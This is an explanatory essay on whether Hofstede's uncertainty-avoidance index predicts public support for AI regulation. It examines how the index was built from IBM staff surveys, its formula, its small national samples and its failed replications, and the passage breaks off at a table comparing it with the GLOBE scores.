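# Do Hofstede's Uncertainty-Avoidance Scores Predict Public Support for AI Regulation?

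## What the question asks

People in some countries want stricter rules for artificial intelligence (AI) than people in others, and one explanation in the research literature is cultural. Some researchers argue that publics that dislike ambiguity should want firm rules for a technology whose effects nobody can foresee. If so, the uncertainty-avoidance index, which has existed for decades, should show where people will accept strict AI rules without the need for a poll. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) found no significant direct link between the index and a preference for government regulation, only an indirect one through particular worries about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, cites that paper but reports as a finding that people in high-scoring countries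 such as Poland, France and Italy are more likely to demand strong oversight.

Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch social psychologist, created the index. He joined IBM in 1965, founded its personnel research department and helped introduce employee opinion surveys in its subsidiaries around the world. During a leave in the early 1970s, he noticed that the answers differed by country in a regular way. His book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) turned those differences into four scales, which he called dimensions, for comparing 40 countries. Two more dimensions followed later. Each dimension ranks countries, not individuals, by their average answers.

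Uncertainty avoidance, one of Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, is the extent to which members of a culture "feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations", in the definition that Wilczek and colleagues quote. The index runs from roughly 0 to 100, and among the ten European countries in their study Denmark has the lowest value (23) and Poland the highest (93). The Culture Factor's *The maps of the 6-D Model of National Culture*, a consultancy's guide to an updated set of scores, says that the scores are meaningful only as comparisons between countries. *The 6D model of national culture*, the summary on Hofstede's own website, describes uncertainty avoidance as anxiety and distrust in the face of the unknown and a wish for fixed habits and rituals, and says it has nothing to do with avoiding risk or following rules. Linking a high score to a wish for AI legislation therefore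 requires a separate argument.

### Four claims

The claim that the index predicts support for AI rules can mean that its scores correlate with support, that they can be used to forecast it, that they explain it, or that they cause it. A household barometer shows how these differ. Its needle falls before storms, so its readings correlate with storms, and someone who has watched it for a few winters can use it to forecast the next one. But the needle does not explain the storm. An explanation would describe how air flows into a region of low pressure, rises, cools and drops its water. The needle does not cause the storm either, since pushing it back up with a finger does not change the weather.

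Correlation is the easiest of the four claims to support. A researcher needs answers to the same survey question from many countries, collected at about the same time, and each country's index value. If support for rules tends to be higher where the index is higher, the two correlate, whatever the reason.

To test whether uncertainty-avoidance scores forecast support for AI regulation, a researcher fits a line to the countries already surveyed, records the level of support it implies for other countries, then polls those countries and measures the error. The researcher compares that error with the error from guesses that ignore Hofstede, such as the average of all the countries surveyed so far or the figure from the nearest neighbour. If the scores do not predict support more accurately than those guesses, they are of no use for forecasting, even if they correlate with support.

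Much of the literature uses "predict" more loosely than this. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes uncertainty avoidance as the main predictor of regulation preferences in the European study, but it uses "predictor" in the statistical sense of an input variable in an equation. That study did not hold back a country to test whether the equation could forecast its preferences. Forecasting is still a goal, however. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* presents a study of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries as a way to help policymakers anticipate how different nations will receive new AI.

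To explain opinion, a researcher has to set out the steps that lead from unease about the unknown to support for regulation, find evidence for each step, and show that other explanations fit the evidence less well. High-scoring and low-scoring countries may also differ in wealth, legal tradition and confidence in institutions, any of which might explain a difference in opinion. *Cultural Differences in Machine Learning Adoption* (Eitle and Buxmann, 2020) draws on interviews with 21 experts and attributes both Germany's preparatory work on data management and the absence of data protection regulations in the United States to the gap between the two countries' scores. That may be right, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and nearly any of those differences would explain the comparison equally well.

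The causal claim is about what would happen if a country's uncertainty avoidance changed while everything else stayed the same. No one can assign cultures to countries at random, so the nearest substitute would be to follow countries whose uncertainty avoidance has shifted and check whether opinion on AI changed afterwards. That requires repeated measurements rather than one fixed value per country. A more basic difficulty is that Geert Hofstede describes the dimensions as imagined and not "out there", and he and his critic Brendan McSweeney argued about whether something of that kind can cause anything.

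The four claims can't be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. The index could forecast well without playing any causal role, if it stood in for something else, such as distrust of companies. A cause could also forecast badly if its effect was small compared with everything else that moves opinion. Authors easily move between the claims, often within one paper. Wilczek and colleagues ask how uncertainty avoidance, worries about AI and regulatory preferences are "related", but they write in the discussion that uncertainty avoidance "evokes" concerns and in the conclusion that culture "shapes" preferences. Their opinion data come from a single survey wave in November 2019, which can support "related" but not really "evokes" or "shapes".

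### What the surveys measure

Biały and colleagues note that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. Studying public opinion on AI rules requires separating three survey outcomes. Support for regulation is agreement that AI needs rules. Attitude to AI is whether people like the technology and expect good from it. Trust in a government to regulate is confidence that a particular authority would regulate AI well.

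British polls from 2023 show how far the first and the last can diverge. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, collected them in a review that concentrates on the United States and the United Kingdom. In September of that year 60% of British respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI. In May, 69% had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. At least some of the same public, then, wanted more from an authority whose competence it doubted. (The overlap is at least 29 percentage points if the two samples represent the same population and opinion held steady over the summer.)

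People can also like AI and want rules for it. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States. Yet in an October 2022 survey, support for a dedicated, independent AI regulator was much greater in China and India than in the United States. Treating enthusiasm for AI as a sign of opposition to rules would therefore have ranked these countries in the wrong order.

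Studies that use Hofstede's scores often measure something other than support for rules. Rauchfleisch and colleagues compared the index with 3.8 million tweets about the chatbot ChatGPT and found that users in high-scoring countries were somewhat less likely to post positive ones. But a person who is wary of ChatGPT may want a law, or may just avoid using it. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues found a negative correlation between uncertainty avoidance and a ranking of how ready governments are to use AI, which does not measure public opinion. Trust in particular regulators is also different from support for rules. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in which the median share of people who trusted the European Union to regulate AI was 53%, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China, but someone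 who distrusts all three may still want strict rules at home.

Surveys also measure support for regulation in different ways. In the survey that Wilczek and colleagues used, respondents picked the statement they agreed with most, and 58% chose the one calling for public policy intervention, while 18% chose the one saying that AI providers can deal with ethical issues themselves. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a graded scale of support and models both the average score and the chance that a person scores 5 or more. A country where most people support regulation only weakly could rank high on the first format and low on the second.

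Extreme-risk measures are narrower still. Here they mean pauses, prohibitions, licences, audits or treaties intended to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of such models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). A more drastic proposal is before a court in San Francisco, where Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings of a threat to humanity, Claims Journal reported in "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development".

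A respondent can want rules for hiring software but oppose a halt to AI development, so general support for regulation is a poor guide to opinion on measures like these. Most of the direct evidence comes from the United States. Dreksler and colleagues list a July 2023 poll in which 64% of voters supported licences, evaluations and audits for AI producers, and an August 2023 poll in which 57% of adults felt that AI development should stop until a global ethical framework was in place. They caution that the July poll gave respondents an argument for and against each policy, which may have influenced the answers. Comparisons between countries are rarer. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, which is central to much of the debate about catastrophe, was almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed.

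### Correlations across countries

A correlation across countries treats each country as a single point. One coordinate, x, is the country's index value and the other, y, is its average opinion, for example the percentage of respondents who want government regulation. The correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where i runs over countries and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across them. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

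The number of respondents does not appear in this formula. It affects only how accurately each y is known. Wilczek and colleagues had 7,855 respondents, including 606 in Poland, who all have the same index value, 93. A simple random sample of 606 people estimates a percentage to within about four percentage points either way. Ten times as many Poles would narrow that to little more than one percentage point, but Poland would still be only one of the ten data points in the comparison.

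Ten countries is a very small sample. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, a correlation across ten countries has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero. An observed value of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.9. The threshold is 0.81 with six countries, the number in the survey behind AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), and 0.40 with 25. An ordinary regression on all the individual respondents treats each person as a separate test of the index, which produces far smaller margins of error. Those margins are wrong because people in the same country share much more than an index value. Multilevel models, the standard remedy, allow for what people in a country share, but the number of countries still limits their precision.

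The countries are also not independent draws. All ten in the European example belonged to the European Union at the time of the survey, and neighbours such as Denmark and Sweden share a great deal of history. Denmark, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Ireland score between 23 and 35, while the other six score between 65 and 93. The analysis is therefore close to a comparison of two groups, and any other trait that separates Scandinavia and the British Isles from the rest will correlate with opinion about as well as the index does.

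A correlation between countries also does not show whether the same relation holds between individuals. Even if countries with more anxious populations want more AI regulation on average, the most anxious people within each country might want the least, perhaps because they fear the state as much as the technology. Drawing conclusions about individuals from national averages is the ecological fallacy, and adding more countries does not solve the problem. To find out whether people who feel threatened by the unknown want AI rules, a researcher has to measure both things in the same people.

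## How the index was built from a company survey

The index began as a by-product of IBM's staff surveys, which recorded employees' attitudes and values on standard paper questionnaires. In *The Cultural Relativity of Organizational Practices and Theories* (1983), Hofstede wrote that he came by his data on national cultures "more or less by accident".

IBM surveyed nearly all its employees, from unskilled workers to research scientists, once in the late 1960s and again between 1971 and 1973. Most accounts give a total of 117,000 questionnaires from 66 countries, although Hofstede's 1983 article gives "over 116,000" and The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* gives more than 70 countries. The number of people surveyed was smaller than the number of questionnaires, because the second round went back to the same workforce and many employees must have filled in two. The first published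 scores covered the 40 countries that had enough data for systematic analysis.

### From employees to countries

Hofstede separated attitudes, which are answers to questions such as "how do you like your boss?", from values, which are preferences, such as the type of boss a person would rather have. He built on the value questions because they showed large, steady differences between countries. In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) told his critic McSweeney that he also kept only data that remained stable over both survey rounds.

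That filter suits a search for lasting differences, but if a researcher throws out whatever moved between the two rounds, the rest will look stable over those few years whether culture changes slowly or quickly. The surviving questions therefore can't support Hofstede's further assumption that the dimensions have roots going back centuries. Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, also quote his admission that there had been "a worldwide shift on some questions" between the rounds, and complain that he played it down. A shift of the same size everywhere would not affect the gaps between countries, though, and those gaps were what he wanted to measure.

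In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that, as a trained psychologist, he first tried to analyse the answers across individuals and struggled for a long time before he learned to work with country means. He said in a 2014 conference address that this change unintentionally moved him from personnel psychology into social anthropology. He replaced more than 100,000 questionnaires with a table of 40 rows, one per country. Each column held the average answer to one question or the percentage of employees who gave a particular answer.

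Hofstede ran a factor analysis on that table to find sets of questions whose answers rose and fell together from country to country. Three factors accounted for 50% of the variation between countries. One corresponded to uncertainty avoidance, and he split another in two on theoretical grounds, which made four dimensions.

### Why employees of one firm

Hofstede defended his use of IBM staff, who seem an odd sample for learning about Greeks or Danes in general, by saying that he measured only the differences between national cultures. For that purpose, the samples have to be equivalent to one another but don't have to represent their populations.

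A random sample of Swedes and a random sample of Pakistanis would differ in nationality, but also in schooling, income and type of work, and any of these could produce different answers. A Swedish and a Pakistani sales representative who work for the same American company and sell the same machines differ much less in these other ways, so nationality is the most obvious difference left. To get this benefit, Hofstede also had to match occupations, because IBM did not employ the same mix of people everywhere. Without matching, he might have compared laboratory scientists in one country with sales staff in another.

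The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that IBM employees differed from their compatriots in about the same way in every country, which matching on occupation can't guarantee. A job at a large American computer company around 1970 may have been an ordinary middle-class career in one country and a rare privilege in another. In the second country, the employees could have been unusually secure, well educated or keen to keep their jobs, and any effect this had on their answers would look like national culture.

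The makeup of the company sample may have affected at least one score, the United States' score on a different dimension, individualism. That score dropped noticeably when researchers revised the dimension. The Culture Factor suggests one possible reason is that the original American sample consisted mostly of white employees, whereas the later one followed the census. The uncertainty-avoidance score for the United States comes from the same workforce as the original sample.

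Hofstede checked his results outside IBM. While teaching at IMEDE, a business school in Lausanne, from 1971 to 1973, he gave a 17-item questionnaire containing some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, none of whom worked for companies connected with IBM. The managers all answered in English, whereas each nationality at IBM had received a version in its own language. Hofstede reports that the main country differences reappeared, and he concluded that neither the company nor the translations had produced them.

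This supports the index less than it seems to. The managers averaged about 12 per country, and Hofstede refers readers to chapters 3 and 5 of his 1980 book for the results. Those chapters cover power distance (how far people accept inequality) and individualism, while chapter 4 covers uncertainty avoidance. Translation is a particular concern for this dimension, because one of its questions asks how often people feel nervous, and the nearest word in another language may be milder or stronger.

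### Three questions and a formula

Hofstede did not use the factor itself as the score. He picked three questions from the survey and combined them.

One question asks whether the employee agrees that "company rules should not be broken", even when the employee thinks breaking them would serve the company's interests. Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). James Madison University's *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions* uses this question as its example of how Hofstede assessed uncertainty avoidance. Another asks how long the employee expects to keep working for the company, with four choices: two years at most, two to five years, more than five years but not until retirement, and until retirement. The last asks how often the employee feels nervous or tense at work, from 1 (always) to 5 (never).

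The respondents worked for a computer manufacturer, but the index includes no questions about technology. It also includes none about government or law. The closest question is about whether employees should obey company rules that their employer has already made. A person could strongly agree that they should and still oppose government regulation of industry.

The formula, as Hofstede gives it in *Culture's Consequences*, is

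UAI = 300 − 30r − p − 40s

where r is the country's mean answer on rules, p is the percentage of employees who expect to leave within five years, and s is the mean answer on nervousness. Everything after the 300 has a minus sign, which looks backwards until one remembers how the answers are numbered. A low r means that employees think rules should stand, and a low s means that they are often tense. Both leave more of the 300 in place, as does a low p. A country therefore scores high if its employees respect company rules, plan to stay and feel nervous.

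In theory, the index could range from −150 to 230. If everyone strongly agreed with the statement about rules, nobody planned to leave within five years and everyone always felt nervous, the score would be 300 − 30 − 0 − 40 = 230. With the opposite answers, it would be 300 − 150 − 100 − 200 = −150. Real countries score between 8 and 112 because their average answers are much closer together than these extremes. The constant of 300 puts the scores on the familiar scale of roughly 0 to 100, so a score of 0 does not mean an absence of uncertainty avoidance, and 80 is not twice as much as 40.

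An invented country with 100 employees shows how the sum works.

| Answer | Rules should not be broken | Nervous at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 strongly agree | 5 always |
| 2 | 30 agree | 20 usually |
| 3 | 20 undecided | 45 sometimes |
| 4 | 20 disagree | 20 seldom |
| 5 | 10 strongly disagree | 10 never |
| Mean | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Suppose that 25 of the 100 expect to leave within five years. Then

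UAI = 300 − (30 × 2.7) − 25 − (40 × 3.1) = 300 − 81 − 25 − 124 = 70

which puts the country a little above Germany. Now let 20 of the employees who said they were "sometimes" nervous say "seldom" instead, and change nothing else. The mean on nervousness rises from 3.1 to 3.3 and the index falls by 8, to 62. If half of all employees had chosen the next calmer answer, it would have fallen by 20, to 50, which is close to the score of the United States. Nobody in this example has changed their mind about rules. A 20-point gap between two countries, which a reader might take for a deep difference in how their people feel about order, can arise entirely from half of the respondents ticking an adjacent box about their nerves.

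The weights make the index most sensitive to the nervousness question. A one-point difference on the nervousness scale changes the index by 40 points, compared with 30 for the rules scale.

The worldwide shift between the two survey rounds can distort comparisons between countries surveyed in different rounds. If employees everywhere became calmer by a tenth of a point, every country's index would drop by 4 points. Comparisons within one round would still be valid, but next to countries surveyed earlier, a country surveyed later would look less uncertainty-avoiding than it was.

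### The scores in use

Hofstede's original list had 40 countries. By 1983 he had added ten more, including South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia, and three regions that each pooled several countries. Since 2001 his books have listed 76 countries and regions. According to The Culture Factor, this longer list is based partly on later surveys that repeated or extended the IBM study with other kinds of respondents. In 2022 the consultancy expanded its own list to 102.

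Boyd, in *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*, a handout for a management course, reproduces the table from Hofstede's former website. These are some of its values for uncertainty avoidance:

| Country or region | UAI | Where the score comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 8 | First 40 IBM countries |
| Denmark | 23 | First 40 |
| Sweden | 29 | First 40 |
| China | 30 | Marked "estimated" |
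| Ireland | 35 | First 40 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | First 40 |
| India | 40 | First 40 |
| United States | 46 | First 40 |
| Canada | 48 | First 40 |
| South Africa | 49 | First 40 |
| Australia | 51 | First 40 |
| East Africa | 52 | IBM data, several countries pooled |
| Netherlands | 53 | First 40 |
| West Africa | 54 | IBM data, several countries pooled |
| Germany | 65 | First 40 (West Germany only) |
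| Arab world | 68 | IBM data, several countries pooled |
| Italy | 75 | First 40 |
| Brazil | 76 | First 40 |
| South Korea | 85 | Added by 1983 |
| France | 86 | First 40 |
| Spain | 86 | First 40 |
| Japan | 92 | First 40 |
| Poland | 93 | Marked "estimated" |
| Russia | 95 | Marked "estimated" |
| Greece | 112 | First 40 |

Fifteen countries in Boyd's table are marked "estimated", including most of the formerly communist ones. China and Poland matter most for AI opinion. China is usually the most prominent non-Western case in comparisons of attitudes to AI, and its low score of 30 does not come from the IBM analysis. Poland is at the top of the ten-country comparison by Wilczek and colleagues. Because the outermost points have the most influence on the slope of a line, an estimate from outside the original survey helps determine the result.

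Another problem is that countries in a pooled region share one score. Kenya and Ethiopia both have the East African score of 52, Nigeria and Ghana both have the West African score of 54, and Egypt, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were all part of the Arab group. A researcher who enters these countries separately has an opinion figure for each country but repeats a single cultural measurement within each region.

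To add a country properly, a new survey has to include some countries that already have scores, because answers drift over time and vary between kinds of respondents. If the new country came out 12 points above Germany, which has a score of 65, a researcher could place it at 65 + 12 = 77 on the old scale. With several reference countries, the researcher could average the results or fit a line. The Culture Factor lists this adjustment to earlier studies as a normal step in producing its scores. *Dimension data matrix*, the page from which researchers download Hofstede's figures, keeps results for Nepal and Sri Lanka apart from the main table and lists insufficient comparison with reference countries as a possible reason for such exclusions.

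Researchers can also end up with different numbers for the same country because the download page offers a second file, in which every value lies between 0 and 100. In that file, Greece falls from 112 to 100, Portugal from 104 to 99, Guatemala from 101 to 98 and Uruguay from 100 to 98. The gap between Greece and Uruguay shrinks from 12 points to 2. According to the page, the values outside the 0 to 100 range come from replication studies, but Greece was already well above 100 in the plots Hofstede published in 1983. The choice of file could noticeably change the slope in a study with only a few southern European countries.

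The same website has an interactive map, *Hofstede's globe*, that can fill in values for countries with no valid study. Hofstede's son Gert Jan supplied those values himself. He calls them "guesstimates" and tells people not to use them in research.

### Small samples

The 117,000 questionnaires were spread very unevenly across countries. McSweeney noted in a 2002 critique that Pakistan had 37 respondents in the first round and 70 in the second. Fifteen of the 40 countries had fewer than 200. Singapore, which has the lowest uncertainty-avoidance score, had a single survey of 58 people. Only six countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds.

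Hofstede replied to such objections that 50 well-matched respondents per country are enough. Sampling error depends on how much respondents differ as well as how many there are. If employees in the same job at the same firm answer much alike, a few dozen will give nearly the same average as a few thousand.

The formula allows a rough test of that reply. In the invented country above, the variance of the answers (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1.61 for rules and 0.99 for nervousness, and for the share who expect to leave it is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the three answers are unrelated within each person, and the respondents are a random sample of such employees, the standard error of the index for n people is

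√[(30² × 1.61 + 40² × 0.99 + 100² × 0.1875) / n] ≈ 70 / √n

For a sample of 50 people, the standard error is about 10 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 19 points either way, as large as the gap between the United States and Germany. The margin falls to about 10 points for 200 people and about 4 for 1,000. With 70 respondents in the second round, Pakistan's score would have a margin of about 16 points.

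Matching would narrow these margins, but to bring the margin for 50 people down to 5 points, it would have to cut the spread of answers to about a quarter of what it is in the example. That would mean almost everyone in a country ticked the same box. Hofstede described much more disagreement than that. To illustrate a national difference, he imagined 60% of employees agreeing with a statement in one country and 40% in another. With answers that divided within each country, 50 respondents are too few to place a country on the scale with any precision.

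Random error in the scores tends to weaken correlations across many countries, so it is probably not a major cause of the correlations Hofstede found with outside measures. Most of the western European countries in AI research are among the better-sampled ones, though Ireland and Greece are among the fifteen countries with fewer than 200 respondents. The error is a reason to distrust statements about any one of those fifteen countries, and rankings of countries only a few points apart.

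### Whether the three questions belong together

In 1988 Peter Dorfman and Jon Howell, two American management researchers, raised another objection, which a larger sample would not answer. They argued that the three questions measure different things. One is about a belief (respect for company rules), one about an intention (staying in a job) and one about a feeling (tension at work). These do not obviously add up to a single quantity, and no ordinary test of a person's character would combine them.

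Hofstede replied that the index describes countries, so the three survey answers need not go together within one person. If countries with more nervous workforces also tend to have workforces that are more likely to stay with their employer and to respect rules, the three national averages rise and fall together and can form a scale for comparing countries. Hofstede conceded that people do not usually think of these things as belonging together, and wrote that nobody would have found the connection without research.

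This reply is legitimate and follows from his decision to analyse country means, but it justifies combining the three averages only because they happened to move together across 40 IBM subsidiaries around 1970. The justification therefore depends on whether they also move together elsewhere. Each average also has plausible causes that have little to do with the unknown. Employees may plan to stay because few other firms pay as well, and they may feel tense because managers are harsh or the workload is heavy.

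The nervousness question fits badly even by Hofstede's own standard. He chose values over attitudes because values show people's desires, "not their perceptions of what actually went on", but people who say how often they feel nervous at work are reporting what actually goes on. Of the three questions, only the one about rules is clearly about what people think ought to happen.

Hofstede relied chiefly on validation, his word for correlations between the country scores and outside measures. Across all his dimensions, he counted about 90 significant and independent correlations in the 1980 book and more than 400 by the 2001 edition. So many correlations are hard to attribute to chance, and they suggest that the scores reflect real differences between countries. But they don't establish what the index measures, since a composite can correlate with something because of just one of its parts.

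Two countries can get the same score from different answers, which matters a good deal for predicting support for AI regulation. The invented country scored 70 with means of 2.7 on rules and 3.1 on nervousness, and 25% of employees expecting to leave. Another country could also score 70 with means of 3.5 on rules and 2.6 on nervousness, and 21% expecting to leave. Its employees would be more willing to break rules and more often tense. If respect for rules makes people want AI laws, support should differ between the two countries, but their identical scores would predict the same level in both.

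*A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2020) later also gave the objection some support. It used work-related questions put to more than 50,000 people in 47 countries and found that the components of uncertainty avoidance did not form a coherent measure outside IBM.

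## Whether later surveys reproduce the index

A forecast for 2026 based on scores from around 1970 can work only if countries still rank in roughly the same order. Answers to the three survey questions behind the index should also still correlate across countries, or it is unclear what the score measures.

Most replications report a correlation r between new country scores and the old ones. It is easier to judge after converting it into a statement about rankings. Take two countries at random and check whether both sets of scores put the same one on top. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the share of pairs in the same order is

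1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 1 gives 100%, and a correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as chance. A negative correlation gives less than 50%, so the new scores disagree with the old ones more often than they agree.

### The Chinese Value Survey

The first outside test seemed to support Hofstede. Michael Bond, a psychologist based in Hong Kong, had compared students in nine countries using the Rokeach Value Survey, an American list of values. At Hofstede's suggestion he analysed country means instead of individuals and found four factors, each significantly correlated with one of Hofstede's four dimensions. But with nine countries a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, and comparing four factors with four dimensions gives 16 chances for a correlation to pass that threshold by luck.

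In his 2014 address, Hofstede (2019) recalls wondering with Bond whether they agreed because both were Western researchers. Bond and Chinese colleagues therefore wrote a new questionnaire in Chinese, and local researchers gave it to 50 male and 50 female students in each of 23 countries. The results, published in 1987, again showed four factors. Three correlated with power distance, individualism and masculinity (how far a society separates the emotional roles of men and women), but none correlated with uncertainty avoidance. The remaining factor contrasted perseverance and thrift with respect for tradition, and Hofstede later added it to his model as long-term orientation.

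Hofstede explained that the Chinese Value Survey missed uncertainty avoidance because it did not include the relevant questions, just as the IBM survey had missed long-term orientation. This is a fair defence of the country scores, which only a survey with suitable questions, such as ones about respect for rules, can test. It is a weaker defence of the idea behind them, because Hofstede also wrote, in *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006), that his dimensions describe basic dilemmas of every society and so have a fair chance of appearing in any thorough study of cultures. Uncertainty avoidance did not appear in the Chinese survey, even though it covered a long list of values that Chinese researchers thought important.

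### Hofstede's own questionnaire

Hofstede published such questions himself in a questionnaire called the Values Survey Module, which he issued in 1980 and revised in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. According to Hofstede, the most extensive use of the 1982 version was Hoppe's (1990) doctoral study of elites from 19 countries who had attended seminars in Salzburg. From 1994, the questionnaire had four questions for each dimension.

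Spector, Cooper and colleagues (2001), in *An International Study of the Psychometric Properties of the Hofstede Values Survey*, tested the 1994 version with samples from 23 nations and provinces. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the questions in a scale belong together. For k questions with an average correlation of r̄ between them, the standardised version is

α = k·r̄ / [1 + (k − 1)·r̄]

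Researchers usually want a scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) to be at least 0.70. Spector and colleagues accepted 0.60, which a four-question scale reaches when the average correlation between its questions is only 0.27. Most of the scales, including uncertainty avoidance, fell below 0.60 both in English and in translation. When the team repeated Hofstede's factor analysis on country averages, the five dimensions did not reappear.

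Hofstede (2002) defended the questionnaire in *The pitfalls of cross-national survey research*. Spector and Cooper (2002), in *The Pitfalls of Poor Psychometric Properties*, list three objections in his reply: that consistency between individuals is irrelevant to a measure of countries, that their samples were poorly matched, and that the questionnaire must be reliable because there is so much evidence that it is valid.

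Hofstede made the same point about individuals when he defended the original index against Dorfman and Howell, and his own data illustrate it. IBM employees who planned to stay with the company tended to be less stressed, although planning to stay and stress both raise a country's index. But Spector and Cooper answered that they had also calculated alpha from country averages and got much the same result, with only long-term orientation doing well. They also adjusted for differences in the makeup of their samples and found no improvement.

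Hofstede was right that a score of pure noise could not correlate with outside measures. But most of the correlations he had collected used the IBM scores, so they are not evidence that a later questionnaire with different questions is reliable. The official country scores do not come from the revised versions of the questionnaire.

The current version, from 2013, has done no better on the dimensions that researchers have tested. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) put its questions on individualism, power distance and indulgence (how freely people may satisfy their desires) to 22,863 people, 79% of them students, in 57 countries. Country-level alpha was 0.04 for individualism, −0.71 for power distance and 0.31 for indulgence. A negative alpha means that answers to the questions are, on average, negatively correlated.

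Gerlach and Eriksson also looked at a much more uniform group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. This is close to the matching Hofstede asked for, but alpha was still no higher than 0.37. In the full sample, the new country scores correlated with the official ones at 0.17 to 0.28, so only 55% to 59% of country pairs fall in the same order on both.

Gerlach and Eriksson did not include the uncertainty-avoidance questions, so their study is not evidence against that scale in particular. Still, their results suggest that it is risky to update old country scores with the 2013 questionnaire without first checking that the relevant questions work.

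### Success in Europe, failure across 56 countries

The best replication of the uncertainty-avoidance index comes from Europe. In *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples*, Minkov and Hofstede (2014) built a new measure from questions in the 2010 European Social Survey, which covered the general population of 25 European countries and Israel. The new measure correlated at 0.81 with the original index across 17 countries. They reported that it was internally reliable and predicted similar things to the original.

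A correlation of 0.81 is strong for a comparison across four decades and between computer-company employees and whole populations. It implies that about 80% of country pairs kept their order. With only 17 countries, though, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.93. Even at 0.81, estimating a European country's original score from the new measure would typically produce an error of about 18 points, because the original scores vary so widely. Minkov and Hofstede also had to choose among questions that the European Social Survey had already asked, which left some room to pick those that fitted the original index.

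FORRT's *Culture and Organizations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study as its only replication of Hofstede's work and records it as successful. It omits Minkov's later and much larger tests, which did not reproduce the index.

Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, combined existing data, including the World Values Survey, with a new survey of nearly 53,000 randomly selected people in 56 countries. He concluded that uncertainty avoidance lacks internal reliability. Countries where people approve of restrictive rules and laws did not have more anxiety, which is a serious problem for an index that combines a question about rules with one about nervousness. Approval of such rules was instead associated with collectivism, the opposite pole of individualism.

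Minkov also tested the index against outcomes it is supposed to predict. It did not predict how much people value job security or prefer a safe job, though both are very close to its original subject. It also did not predict trust, racism and xenophobia, subjective well-being, innovation or economic freedom. Minkov calls the dimension an apparent artifact of the IBM data and proposes dropping it. He was hardly hostile to the index, since he had co-written the European replication three years earlier. An advertising agency, MediaCom, paid for the survey and organised it with the consultancy that promotes Hofstede's model, and neither had an obvious interest in this conclusion.

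The IBM questions were about work, while Minkov's 2017 study dealt mostly with society in general, so Hofstede's defenders could still argue that the dimension might exist only in answers about jobs. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, by Minkov and Anneli Kaasa, examined this possibility with questions on work goals and work stress from the International Social Survey Programme, which polls national samples. The questions that should have captured uncertainty avoidance lacked coherence, as already described, and did not correlate with Hofstede's index. An improved version of individualism replicated almost perfectly in the same data, so the data are unlikely to explain the failure.

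The European success is compatible with the failures in wider samples. Within Europe, a preference for rules and a tendency to worry may both differ between Scandinavia and the British Isles and the other countries. The two no longer correlate when African, Asian and Latin American countries are included. The studies suggest, but don't establish, that the index describes a pattern specific to Europe. If so, researchers could have some reason to use it for European opinion on AI, but very little for a comparison that includes India, Brazil and Nigeria.

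### GLOBE's rival scores

Researchers who distrust Hofstede's scores often turn to GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), a project that the American management scholar Robert House conceived in 1991. Between 1994 and 1997, some 170 volunteer collaborators surveyed about 17,000 managers in 951 local food processing, financial services and telecommunications firms in 62 societies. GLOBE describes the respondents as middle managers.

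GLOBE kept Hofstede's term "uncertainty avoidance" but changed what it covers. The project defines it as how far a society relies, and should rely, on norms, rules and procedures to make the future more predictable. Its questions cover order, structured lives and laws, but not feelings of nervousness.

GLOBE has two scores for every dimension, both based on managers' answers on seven-point scales. For "practices", managers described their society as it is, for example whether it spells out requirements in detail so that citizens know what to do, and for "values" they said whether it should. *Uncertainty Avoidance* (2014), a blog summary of the project, gives worldwide averages of 4.16 for practices and 4.62 for values, so managers on average wanted somewhat more order than they saw. American managers averaged 4.15 and 4.00, so they wanted slightly less than they saw.

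Neither of these scores agrees closely with Hofstede's index, though we would expect at least one to. The figures below come from the GLOBE book, as Hofstede reports them, and the last column applies the formula for pairs of countries.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs of countries in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
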